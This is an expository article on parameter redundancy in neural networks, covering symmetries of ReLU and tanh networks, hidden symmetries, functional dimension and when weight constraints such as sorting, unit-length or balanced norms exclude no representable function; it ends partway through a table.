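# Parameter redundancy in deep networks: when does constraining the weights restrict the functions a network can represent?

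## What is the difference between a network's weights and its function?

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the formula turns inputs, such as the pixels of an image, into useful outputs, such as a label. In most networks, many different parameter settings give the same function, meaning they produce exactly the same output for every possible input. This is called parameter redundancy.

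Redundancy matters because engineers and theorists often constrain the weights, for example by keeping them small, setting most of them to zero, or forcing two of them to be equal. Any such constraint excludes some weight settings, but the network may still be able to represent every function it could before, because a permitted setting can produce the same function as an excluded one.

### Parameters, functions and the map between them

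A network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a feedforward network, the neurons form layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

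The architecture is the fixed plan: the layers, their widths (the number of neurons in each), their connections and the activation function. The parameters are all the weights and biases taken together. Just as a pair of numbers marks a point in the plane, a full list of parameters marks a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A small network with one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output computes

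output = v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c,

which has seven parameters. Its graph consists of straight pieces with at most two bends.

Petersen and Zech (2025) warn in their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that different weights, and even different architectures, can yield the same function. It is therefore risky to speak of "the weights of a function". In *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) define a network as a list of weights and biases, and its realisation as the function that this list computes. The realisation map sends each parameter setting to its function. The function set, which machine-learning texts also call the hypothesis space, contains every function that the map produces from allowed parameter values.

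The fibre of a function under this map is the set of all parameter settings that compute it. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi et al., 2025) takes this definition from algebraic geometry. In the seven-parameter network, swapping the two hidden neurons along with their weights only reorders a sum, so the old and new settings lie in the same fibre. A change of parameters that leaves the function the same on every input is called a symmetry.

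Fibres of one network can differ greatly in size. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, analysed the seven-parameter network with a further ReLU on its output. In one region of parameter space, five numbers determine the function: the positions of two bends, two slopes and a height. The other two dimensions are therefore redundant. In another region, one hidden neuron's only effect is to make the total negative, which the final ReLU turns into zero. The function then has one bend and one slope, so five of the seven dimensions are redundant.

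The distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to the distance between their functions. A small enough change to the weights changes the function only slightly over a bounded range of inputs, but a small change to the function can require a large change to the weights. Petersen and colleagues proved that the functions in a sequence of networks can shrink uniformly to zero even though any sequence of weights that produces them is unbounded.

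### The smallest example

Two weights in a row, with no bias and no activation function, are enough to show what a constraint can do. Let the network be

y = a·b·x.

The output y = abx depends on the weights a and b only through their product p = ab, which is the slope of a straight line through the origin. The pairs (2, 3), (6, 1) and (−1, −6) all give y = 6x. The function set contains one line for every real slope. In the plane of a and b, the weight pairs that give a nonzero slope p form its fibre, the hyperbola ab = p, and the fibre of slope zero is the pair of axes. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) uses a product of this kind as a warm-up for the attention layers of language models, where two matrices also affect the output only through their product.

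If a designer fixes a = 1, the slope p = ab equals b, which can still be any number, so the network can still represent every slope. Restricting a to 1 or −1 also removes no functions. If the designer instead ties the weights so that a = b, then p = a², which is never negative, and the network can no longer represent lines with a negative slope. Fixing a = 1 and tying the weights both leave one free number, but only tying removes functions.

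On the drawing the difference is easy to see. The line a = 1 crosses every hyperbola, and it crosses the horizontal axis too. The diagonal a = b crosses the hyperbolas with positive p and misses those with negative p altogether. A few more rules show how little the count of free parameters reveals:

| Rule on the weights | Slopes that remain | Functions lost |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | all | none |
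| a = b or a = −b | all | none |
| a = b | zero and positive | every negative slope |
| a and b both positive | positive | zero and every negative slope |
| a and b both between −1 and 1 | from −1 to 1 | every steeper slope |
| a and b both rational | rational | every irrational slope |

If both weights must be positive, the network still has two free parameters but can represent only half of its original functions. Requiring the weights to be equal in size, with either sign allowed for each, leaves only one free parameter, yet the network can still represent every original function.

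### The test for a constraint

A constraint on the weights is equivalent if the network can still represent every function it could before, and restrictive if at least one function is lost. The fibre of a function is the set of all parameter settings that compute it, so a function remains representable exactly when its fibre contains at least one permitted setting. A constraint is therefore equivalent exactly when every fibre contains a permitted setting. In symbols, if Θ is the set of all settings, C the set of permitted ones and ρ the realisation map, then ρ(C) = ρ(Θ) if and only if C contains a point of ρ⁻¹(f) for every f in ρ(Θ).

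The usual way to prove that a constraint excludes no function is to give a recipe that converts any weights into permitted ones without changing the function. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) gives one for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For each neuron, it divides the incoming weights and bias by their joint length and multiplies the outgoing weight by the same length, then sorts the neurons into a fixed order. Neurons whose incoming weights and bias are all zero stay at zero. The output is the same for every input, so requiring sorted neurons of length one or zero excludes no function. Robert Hecht-Nielsen used the same idea for the ordering of neurons in 1990, when he constructed a cone in parameter space that contains a reordered copy of every point, as Zhao, Walters and Yu recount in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

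To prove that a constraint restricts a network, it is enough to find one function the network can no longer represent, but the proof must rule out every weight setting in that function's fibre. Known symmetries may not account for all of these settings. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single neuron, ReLU(wx + b), which outputs zero everywhere both when w = 0 and b = 0 and when w = 0 and b = −1. No reordering or rescaling turns one setting into the other. A rule that forbids b = 0 excludes the first setting and all its rescaled copies, but the neuron can still represent the zero function with the second. Known symmetries can therefore show that a constraint is harmless, but showing that it is harmful requires an argument about the function itself, such as "p = a² is never negative".

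### What counts as the same function

So far "same" has meant equal on all inputs, which is the strictest sense. The pairs (2, 3) and (6, 1) are the same in this sense because both give 6x for every x. Many practical purposes don't need a standard this strict, and Zhao and colleagues set out several weaker ones, including equality on a given batch of data and equality of the training loss.

Two networks can give the same outputs on a dataset and still compute different functions. If a hidden ReLU neuron switches on only for inputs above 100, and every input in the data is below 100, deleting the neuron changes the function but not its outputs on the data. Large networks can change in many such ways. A dataset of 1,000 inputs with one output each has only 1,000 outputs to preserve, so by a bound that Grigsby and colleagues give, a network with a million parameters has at least 999,000 independent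 directions in which a small change to the weights leaves all those outputs fixed, to first order.

In a still looser sense, two networks are equivalent if they make the same decisions. Suppose the network y = abx classifies an input as "yes" when its output is positive. Then 2x and 6x are different functions that classify the same inputs as "yes". Only three decision rules are possible: yes for positive x, yes for negative x, and never yes. Restricting both weights to −1, 0 and 1 reduces the possible slopes from infinitely many to three, but the network can still represent all three rules.

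Each looser standard of equivalence merges fibres into larger groups, which are more likely to contain a weight setting that the constraint permits. If a constrained network can compute the same functions as the unconstrained one on all inputs, it can therefore also match them on the data and in its decisions. The reverse does not hold, so a constrained network that makes the same decisions may still be unable to compute the same functions.

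### What size of network the comparison allows

The verdict also depends on whether the constrained network may grow. At the same size, keeping a and b between −1 and 1 limits the slope to the same range, and y = 10x is out of reach. Now allow a larger network, with n such products side by side:

y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ)·x.

With ten products, the size-limited network can again represent a slope of 10, and with enough products it can represent any slope. Tying the weights imposes a restriction that extra width can't remove. If each aᵢ equals bᵢ, the slope is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative however many products the network has.

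In two results about ReLU networks, extra parameters can compensate for a constraint on the weights, as with the size limit. *On the Universal Approximability and Complexity Bounds of Quantized ReLU Neural Networks* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2018) studies networks whose weights are restricted to a small set of values. For a wide class of functions, such a network needs at most on the order of log⁵(1/ε) times as many weights as an unrestricted one to approximate a target within an error ε. *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) contains a construction that uses extra parameters to keep all weights at 2 or below.

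When the network may have any size, the usual standard is universal approximation. Petersen and Zech call a set of functions a universal approximator if, for every continuous target function, every closed and bounded region of inputs and every tolerance ε > 0, the set contains a function that stays within ε of the target throughout that region. Networks with one hidden layer and unlimited width have this property exactly when the activation function is not a polynomial. This theorem covers all the activation functions in common use and many others. Polynomial activations fail because they limit the degree of the functions the network can compute. With the activation z², for example, a network with one hidden layer computes only polynomials of degree at most two, however many neurons it has.

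A constraint can preserve universal approximation and still remove functions from the network an engineer plans to build. Universal approximation only requires getting arbitrarily close to a function, whereas equivalence requires matching it exactly. With rational weights, for example, y = abx can get arbitrarily close to y = √2·x but never equal it. Universal approximation also usually describes a family of networks of growing size. A ReLU network of fixed size can make only a limited number of bends, so no single ReLU architecture is a universal approximator, although Petersen and Zech also present a specially built activation function for which a fixed size is enough.

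### Exact symmetry, approximate redundancy and training

People call weights "redundant" in different senses, which need different kinds of evidence. One is exact symmetry, where some change to the parameters leaves the output the same on every input. We can prove this algebraically from the network's formula, without any data. This kind of redundancy determines whether a constrained network can represent the same functions as the unconstrained one.

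A trained network has approximate redundancy when some of its parameters can be changed or removed with little effect on its outputs for the data of interest, though its function does change. Pruning, which removes weights during or after training, relies on this redundancy. Marchetti and colleagues point to experiments in which sparse subnetworks often match the full model's performance. Such an experiment shows that one useful function has a good sparse substitute, but the full network may still be able to compute many other functions that no equally sparse version can match.

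Gradient descent, the standard training method, can follow different paths for two models that represent the same set of functions. In *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) multiplied the weights of a linear model by one extra parameter, which did not let the model represent any new functions. But with a small learning rate and parameters that started near zero, gradient descent on the enlarged model behaved like gradient descent on the original with momentum and a changing learning rate.

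The example y = abx shows where the difference comes from. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with the slope p, and let η be the learning rate. Training p directly moves it by −ηg. Training a and b separately changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, and multiplying out gives

new slope = p − ηg(a² + b²) + η²g²·ab.

For small η the last term is negligible, and the slope moves a² + b² times as far as it would if trained directly. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute y = x, but this factor is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). A step with the same small learning rate therefore changes the slope about fifty times as much from (10, 0.1) as from (1, 1).

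## Which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged?

In the network y = abx, tripling a and dividing b by 3 does not change the slope. Hidden neurons with an activation function allow fewer changes of this kind, and the activation function determines which ones. The four standard changes are reordering neurons, rescaling them, flipping their signs, and mixing them with an invertible matrix. Mathematicians have studied when this list is complete since 1990. It is incomplete for ReLU networks, and in April 2026 an example with three neurons contradicted a lemma from an earlier proof.

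### The standard symmetries

Take the network with two hidden ReLU neurons again, with these weights:

output = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 5·ReLU(x + 1).

Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the function unchanged if each neuron keeps its own weights and bias. A layer of n neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings, which is 6 for three neurons and 3,628,800 for ten. Reordering works for any activation function, provided all neurons in the layer share it.

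Rescaling depends on a special property of ReLU. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so a neuron's incoming weights and bias can grow by a factor c while its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor:

3·ReLU(2x − 4) = 6·ReLU(x − 2) = 0.3·ReLU(20x − 40).

Each hidden neuron has its own factor c, which can take any positive value. The factor can't be negative, because ReLU(3) is 3 but −ReLU(−3) is 0.

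The activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, has the opposite properties. It is symmetric about the origin, tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the sign of every weight and the bias of one neuron changes nothing:

3·tanh(2x − 4) = −3·tanh(−2x + 4).

Rescaling the weights of a tanh neuron changes the function, since tanh(2) is about 0.96 while 2·tanh(1) is about 1.52. If no neuron is superfluous, a layer of n tanh neurons has 2ⁿ·n! equivalent settings, which come from flipping signs and reordering neurons. Moving continuously from one of these settings to another changes the function along the way.

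Two layers with no activation function between them have far more freedom. Suppose the hidden neurons compute h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the output is 2h₁ + 3h₂. If the first neuron computes x₁ + x₂ instead, changing the output weights to 2 and 1 restores the function, because 2(x₁ + x₂) + x₂ = 2x₁ + 3x₂. In general, if W holds the incoming weights and V the outgoing ones, any invertible matrix M gives

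(VM⁻¹)(MW) = VW.

For a layer of width n, M has n² free entries. Some pairs of matrices in the attention layers of language models can be changed in the same way without changing the function.

With a ReLU between the layers, most choices of M change the function. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, 2·ReLU(x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂) equals 2, but 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂) equals 0. The only matrices M that leave the function unchanged for every setting of the weights are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

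### When the list is complete: tanh networks

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, traces the search for a complete list of symmetries back to Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 work. Two years later Héctor Sussmann settled the case of tanh networks with one hidden layer. Sussmann proved that reorderings and sign flips account for every equivalent setting unless at least one of these conditions holds:

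- a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero;
- a neuron's incoming weights are all zero, so that its output is constant;
- two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias;
- two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

In each of these cases, a smaller network can compute the same function. For example, if two neurons both compute tanh(2x + 1), their outgoing weights affect the function only through their sum. The weights 3 and 1 give the same function as 10 and −6, and a single neuron with outgoing weight 4 could replace both. Sussmann also proved the converse, that if a smaller network can compute the function, one of the four conditions holds. Any redundancy in these tanh networks beyond the standard symmetries therefore means that the network has more neurons than it needs to compute its function.

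Farrugia-Roberts worked out the full fibres for these exceptions. Without a spare neuron, the equivalent settings are isolated points. With one, any two equivalent settings are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function stays the same. Another neuron's weights can move gradually into the spare neuron, which frees that other neuron, and so on until the neurons have traded places. If at least half the neurons are spare, seven straight segments are always enough. Such settings are a vanishingly small share of parameter space, but training does not sample settings at random and may be more likely to reach them.

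Other researchers extended Sussmann's theorem. In 1993 Albertini and colleagues covered a wider class of activation functions, and Albertini and Eduardo Sontag covered certain recurrent networks, which feed some of their outputs back in as inputs. In 1994 Charles Fefferman covered tanh networks with several hidden layers. These results all exclude some exceptional settings.

### Reading a ReLU network's weights from its folds

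For ReLU networks, the usual approach is geometric. With two inputs, the graph of the function is a surface made of flat pieces that meet along folds. Each neuron in the first hidden layer folds the surface along the straight line where it switches on or off. A neuron in the second hidden layer also makes a fold, but its input depends on the outputs of the first layer, so its fold changes direction wherever it crosses a first-layer fold. The pattern of folds can therefore show which neurons come first, where each one switches on, and how strongly they are connected.

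In 2020 David Rolnick and Konrad Kording turned this observation into a procedure for recovering the weights. The procedure requires that the folds of every two neurons in adjacent layers cross, and that later layers do not flatten the surface near those crossings. Weights are called identifiable if the function they compute determines them up to reordering and rescaling. Any other change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged is called a hidden symmetry.

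Two groups then looked for architectures that have identifiable parameter settings. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert, also in 2020, studied networks in which no layer is wider than the one before. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick studied networks in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input, in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023).

Grillo and Montúfar (2026) explain the limits of these proofs in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. Rolnick and Kording's argument shows that no second setting with crossing, visible folds gives the same function, but it leaves open whether a setting without them could. Phuong and Lampert ruled out every other generic setting, meaning one that avoids exact coincidences such as three folds through one point. Almost all settings are generic, but a single non-generic setting that gives the same function is enough to make a network non-identifiable.

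### How hidden symmetries arise

The simplest source of hidden symmetry is a dead neuron, one that outputs zero for every input. A ReLU layer's outputs are never negative, so if h₁ and h₂ are two of them, a neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(−2h₁ − h₂ − 1) is dead. Changing the −2 to −2.1 doesn't change the network's function, and neither does any change to the neuron's outgoing weights. Small changes to the weights leave the neuron dead, so networks like this one fill a region of parameter space.

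Grigsby and colleagues describe further mechanisms that don't require a dead neuron. If two neurons in consecutive layers are never on at the same time, the weight between them has no effect, because either the earlier neuron sends zero or the later one outputs zero. A later layer can also flatten part of the surface, erasing details that earlier weights produced there. If a layer's outputs all lie in a flat slice of the space available to them, some changes to the weights of a neuron in the next layer make no difference on that slice.

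Another kind of hidden symmetry comes from the identity

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

For any x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. For example, x = 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3, and x = −3 gives 0 − 3 = −3. Replacing ReLU(z) with ReLU(−z) therefore changes the function only by a linear term. The neuron becomes active on the opposite side of the boundary z = 0, but the boundary stays in the same place. If several neurons are flipped at once, their linear terms may cancel, which leaves the function unchanged.

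Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The two networks are

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6,

g = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

Applying the identity to each pair of neurons gives

f − g = (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) − 6 + 10 = 0.

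So f and g are the same function. At (0, 0), both networks output −6, even though all three neurons are off in f and on in g. Reordering or rescaling the neurons can't turn one network into the other, because neither operation can reverse the direction of a neuron's incoming weights. Those directions are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in f, and their opposites in g.

The network f meets all the geometric conditions of a lemma that Grigsby and colleagues used to prove their theorem, yet it has a hidden symmetry, which the lemma rules out. The example works only if the incoming weights of the flipped neurons, each multiplied by its outgoing weight, add up to exactly zero, as (1, 1) + (−1, 0) + (0, −1) does. Changing a single 1 to 1.01 breaks this balance. Ramakrishnan also proved that in networks with one hidden layer, every setting of the weights has others arbitrarily close to it that have only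 the standard symmetries. Apart from obvious redundancies such as duplicate neurons, the only hidden symmetries in these networks are flips whose linear terms cancel.

Grillo and Montúfar gave a proof that avoids this problem. Their definition of a generic setting excludes such exact cancellations. They built networks whose folds cross and stay visible, and showed that any generic setting with the same function must have the same pattern of crossings. The non-generic settings have fewer dimensions than the full parameter space, so they can produce only a thin subset of the functions. Discarding that subset still leaves a region of identifiable settings. The result holds for every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. It therefore confirms the 2023 conclusion for such networks and extends it to many more. The case of layers with a single neuron remains open.

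### Counting the redundant dimensions

Identifiable settings make it possible to say exactly how much redundancy an architecture has. The measure is the functional dimension, the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes can alter the function. To compute it, choose a finite list of inputs X and record how each output changes as each parameter θᵢ changes. The rank of the resulting matrix of derivatives is the number of independent directions visible on those inputs. The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest rank that any inputs and any parameter setting can give:

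functional dimension = max over θ and X of rank(∂f_θ(X)/∂θ).

For ReLU networks whose input and hidden layers have width at least two, Grillo and Montúfar proved that

functional dimension = number of parameters − number of hidden neurons.

Each hidden neuron has one rescaling factor, which uses up one dimension. Near an identifiable setting, nothing else can vary without changing the function.

Consider a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, a size often used to classify handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Its parameters are

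- 784 × 100 = 78,400 weights into the hidden layer, and 100 biases;
- 100 × 10 = 1,000 weights into the output layer, and 10 biases.

The network has 79,510 parameters and 100 hidden neurons. Its functional dimension is the difference, 79,410, so the exact continuous redundancy is 100 dimensions, or about 0.13 per cent of the parameters.

The hidden neurons can also be arranged in 100! orders, a number with 158 digits, but fixing the order removes no dimensions. Requiring the neurons to be sorted by bias keeps only one part in 100! of parameter space, but that part still has 79,510 dimensions. In the same way, a line divides a plane into two mirror-image halves, and each half is still two-dimensional.

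The same layer widths give very different counts with other activation functions:

| Activation in the hidden layer | Functional dimension | Redundant dimensions | Source of the continuous redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 79,410 | 100 | one scale per hidden neuron |
| tanh | 79,510 | 0 | none |
| none | 7,850 | 71,660 | mixing and surplus neurons |

Without an activation function, the network's function is determined by a 10-by-784 matrix and ten constants, or 7,850 numbers in total, so about 90 per cent of the dimensions of its parameter space are redundant. Mixing the hidden neurons by an invertible matrix accounts for at most 100² = 10,000 of these. Most of the rest are redundant because ten linear hidden neurons could compute the same functions as the hundred.

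If a rule leaves fewer than 79,410 of the ReLU network's parameters free to vary, it excludes some functions, because the permitted settings have too few dimensions to produce the whole function set. For example, requiring 795 parameters, or 1 per cent, to be zero leaves 78,715 free. This excludes some functions even if the designer can choose which parameters to set to zero, because there are only finitely many choices, and finitely many sets of dimension 78,715 can't fill one of dimension 79,410.

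### Redundancy without a spare neuron

A tanh network with one hidden layer has redundancy beyond the standard symmetries only if a network with one fewer neuron could compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar proved that deep ReLU networks can have such redundancy even when every neuron is necessary.

Their construction starts from two neurons in the last hidden layer whose incoming weights and biases are all positive. The previous layer never outputs a negative number, so these two neurons are always on and ReLU has no effect on them. If they compute u₁ and u₂, and an output uses v₁u₁ + v₂u₂, then

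v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ = v₁(u₁ + 0.1u₂) + (v₂ − 0.1v₁)u₂.

We can therefore add a small multiple of the second neuron to the first, just as we can between two linear layers. The 2-by-2 matrix that mixes the neurons has four entries. Two of them correspond to ordinary rescaling, and the other two give new directions in which the weights can move without changing the function.

Counting dimensions shows that no hidden neuron can be removed. For example, a network with 2 inputs, hidden layers of 2 and 4 neurons, and 2 outputs meets the theorem's conditions. It has 28 parameters and 6 hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is 28 − 6 = 22. In the region with two always-on neurons, the two extra symmetries reduce this to 20. A network with one fewer neuron in the second hidden layer has functional dimension 18, and a network with one fewer in the first has at most 16. A 20-dimensional family of functions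 can't fit into sets of dimension 18 or less, so most functions in the family need all six hidden neurons.

The theorem covers every architecture with at least two hidden layers, all widths at least two, and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. The same architecture can therefore have one region where the weights are identifiable and another where they are not, even though both regions contain networks with no removable neurons. So testing for removable neurons is not enough to find all exact redundancy.

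### How common hidden symmetries are

To see how often hidden symmetries occur before training, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random parameter settings for each of several architectures with a single output. They used a standard initialisation for ReLU networks, and estimated the functional dimension of each setting from the derivatives at a large sample of random inputs. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum, the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons:

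| Width of input and hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Greater depth made full functional dimension much rarer. It became more common when the input and hidden layers widened together, but slightly less common when the researchers kept the input at five dimensions and widened only the hidden layers. They suggest that the folds of neurons in adjacent layers are more likely to cross when the input has more dimensions, and that neurons in deeper networks are more likely to be dead or to flatten what earlier layers built.

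These figures measure only continuous redundancy. Ramakrishnan's network f, with 13 parameters and 3 hidden neurons, has the full functional dimension of 10 despite having a hidden symmetry, because flipping its neurons jumps to a separate setting of the parameters instead of moving there continuously. Functional dimension estimated from a finite sample of inputs can also be too low, but never too high, because the sample can miss some ways in which the function changes.

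For networks with two hidden layers, the first of them no wider than the input, there is now an exact answer. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, count the output as the third layer. They proved that, if the first hidden layer has at least two neurons, a generic setting is non-identifiable exactly when the signs in the second hidden layer show at least one of these patterns:

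- some neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is dead;
- some neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on;
- one first-layer neuron has a positive weight to every second-layer neuron, while all other second-layer weights and all second-layer biases are negative.

The last pattern produces a symmetry that no single layer has on its own. Consider the second-layer neuron

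ReLU(2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 4).

The second-layer neuron can switch on only when x₁ is above 2, so the first-layer neuron can start to respond at 1 instead of 0 if the second-layer bias is adjusted to match. Replacing ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(x₁ − 1) lowers the second-layer neuron's total input by 2 wherever x₁ is at least 1, and raising its bias from −4 to −2 compensates exactly. Where x₁ is below 1, both versions output zero. If there are several second-layer neurons of this kind, each needs its own change of bias to match the shift in the first layer.

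Because the test uses only signs, it also shows how rare these patterns are. For hidden widths n₁ and n₂, Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved that the identifiable share of parameter space lies between

1 − n₂·2^(−n₁) − n₁·2^(−n₁n₂) and (1 − 2^(−(n₁+1)))^n₂.

That is between 84 and 92 per cent when both widths are 5, and between 99.0 and 99.5 per cent when both are 10. The same bounds hold for any random initialisation that draws weights and biases independently and makes positive and negative values equally likely.

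Grigsby and colleagues' estimate was only 48 per cent with one more hidden layer of width 10. Their sampling may explain part of the difference, but depth itself also creates redundancy. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks with three hidden layers in which the first two layers together are identifiable, and so are the last two, but all three together are not. The outputs of the first two layers may cover only part of the range needed to identify the third layer's weights. Checking a deep ReLU network two layers at a time can therefore miss some of its symmetries, and no complete description of them exists yet.

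## When does a constraint on the weights exclude no function?

To prove that a constraint excludes no function, it is enough to find one kind of symmetry that can carry every parameter setting to a permitted one. A complete list of symmetries isn't needed. Reordering neurons does this for constraints on their order, and rescaling does it for constraints on the length of their weight vectors. Neither can turn a nonzero weight into zero, so they can't show the same for constraints that require exact zeros.

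### Sorting the neurons

Requiring hidden neurons to be in order of increasing bias excludes no function at the same width, because reordering neurons along with their weights doesn't change the function. In a deep network, sorting one layer reorders the incoming weights of the next but doesn't change its biases, so every layer can be sorted.

Tanh networks also allow sign flips. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, combined flips and reorderings to derive simple conditions that define a wedge and a cone in parameter space, each a minimal region that still contains a setting for every function. Reed and Marks (1999), in the textbook *Neural Smithing*, count 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings for ten tanh neurons, so one cone fills about one 3.7-billionth of the space. They mention a test on a tiny logic problem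 in which staying inside one cone halved the time of a random search. They see no good reason to restrict gradient descent this way, because the cones are identical copies.

A constraint excludes no function as long as it permits at least one weight setting for each function, so the permitted setting doesn't have to be unique. In 1997 Rüger and Ossen proposed flipping each tanh neuron whose bias is negative, then sorting the neurons by bias. Farrugia-Roberts points out that this can give different results for two networks with the same function. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its bias can be 1 or 2 without affecting the function, and the procedure leaves either value unchanged.

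Spare neurons matter when comparing two networks by their sorted forms. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that first removes spare neurons, by merging duplicate neurons and moving the output of constant ones into the output bias, and then fixes signs and sorts the neurons that remain. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the algorithm returns the same parameters for both.

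### Unit-length weights

Qin, Zhou and Xiu (2018), in *Reducing Parameter Space for Neural Network Training*, proved that ReLU neurons need only incoming weights of length 1. Their network has one hidden layer and no output bias:

output = c₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_N·ReLU(w_N·x + b_N),

where each wⱼ is a list of weights, one per input.

If a neuron's weights w have length r > 0, the proof divides w and b by r and multiplies c by r. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so

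2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 10) = 10·ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 2).

A neuron whose weights are all zero needs separate treatment, because nothing can rescale a zero vector to length 1. Such a neuron sends out the same number, c·ReLU(b), for every input. If b is zero or negative, that number is zero and the neuron can go. If b is positive, the neuron adds the constant cb, which unit-length neurons then have to supply. Qin and colleagues use four of them. For any unit vector u, write t = u·x. Then for every α > 0,

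ReLU(t + α/2) − ReLU(t − α/2) + ReLU(−t + α/2) − ReLU(−t − α/2) = α.

This follows from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The outer two terms add up to t + α/2 and the inner two to −t + α/2, so t cancels.

The theorem therefore guarantees equivalence only if the width can change, and the constrained network sometimes needs extra neurons. For example, a single neuron with w = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 outputs 1 everywhere, but a single constrained neuron, c·ReLU(x + b) or c·ReLU(−x + b), is never a nonzero constant. If the number of neurons is unlimited, constrained and unconstrained networks represent the same functions, and both are universal approximators.

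An output bias can absorb the constant cb, so no extra neurons are needed. The idle neuron can then take any unit-length weights, with its outgoing weight set to zero. Most practical networks have biases in every layer, so requiring unit-length weights excludes none of their functions, even at the same width. In a deep network, the conversion runs from the input towards the output so that each step leaves the layers already converted unchanged.

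### Bounded biases

Once the weights have length 1, Qin and colleagues can also limit the biases, provided the inputs come from a bounded region. Let X be the greatest distance of any input from the origin. Then w·x lies between −X and X, and biases outside that range are unnecessary:

- If b < −X, the neuron never switches on, so it can go.
- If b > X, the neuron is always on and ReLU has no effect. All such neurons together compute one linear function plus a constant, which takes at most six neurons with permitted biases: two for the linear part and four for the constant.

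The number of neurons can therefore fall or rise. Twenty always-on neurons shrink to six, but a single one may grow to six. An output bias again keeps the width fixed, since an always-on neuron satisfies

ReLU(w·x + b) = ReLU(w·x + X) + (b − X)

for every input in the region, and the output bias can take over b − X.

The bounded region is essential. With one input between −1 and 1, the rule allows bends only between −1 and 1. ReLU(x + 5) bends at −5, so the constrained network can't represent it over the whole real line.

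For deeper ReLU networks, Qin and colleagues double the limit on the size of the bias at each layer, from X to 2X to 4X. Their derivation bounds each output of a layer separately, but a neuron in the next layer receives all of them together. Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, so X is 1, and four first-layer neurons all compute ReLU(x + 1), which is at most 2. A second-layer neuron with four weights of ½, a weight vector of length 1, then receives up to 4. With a bias of −3 it still switches on for some inputs, although the stated limit is 2. This leaves a gap in the proof, but it doesn't show that a function is lost, since other weights may produce the same one. A second-layer limit of 2X√n, where n is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer, would close the gap there.

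### Equal incoming and outgoing norms

Another constraint requires each ReLU neuron's incoming parameters (weights and bias together) to have the same length as its outgoing weights. If the lengths are p and q, multiplying the incoming parameters by √(q/p) and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor makes both lengths √(pq) without changing the network's function. For example, lengths of 8 and 2 become 4 and 4. If either length is zero, the neuron contributes nothing, so all its parameters can be set to zero.

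In a deep network, balancing one neuron can unbalance others, because its outgoing weights are incoming weights for the next layer. A minimisation argument avoids this problem. Among all parameter settings that compute a given function, at least one has the smallest sum of squared parameters, because the set of these settings is closed. If some neuron in that setting had p ≠ q, balancing it would replace p² + q² in the sum with 2pq, which is smaller by (p − q)². The sum is already the smallest possible, so every neuron must be balanced. The constraint therefore excludes no function at any depth, even with the width fixed. The argument is also consistent with a remark in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) that weight decay, a training penalty on squared weights, promotes this balance.

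For one hidden layer, the width each rule needs is as follows:

| Rule for ReLU neurons | With an output bias | Without an output bias |
|---|---|---|
| sorted by bias | same width | same width |
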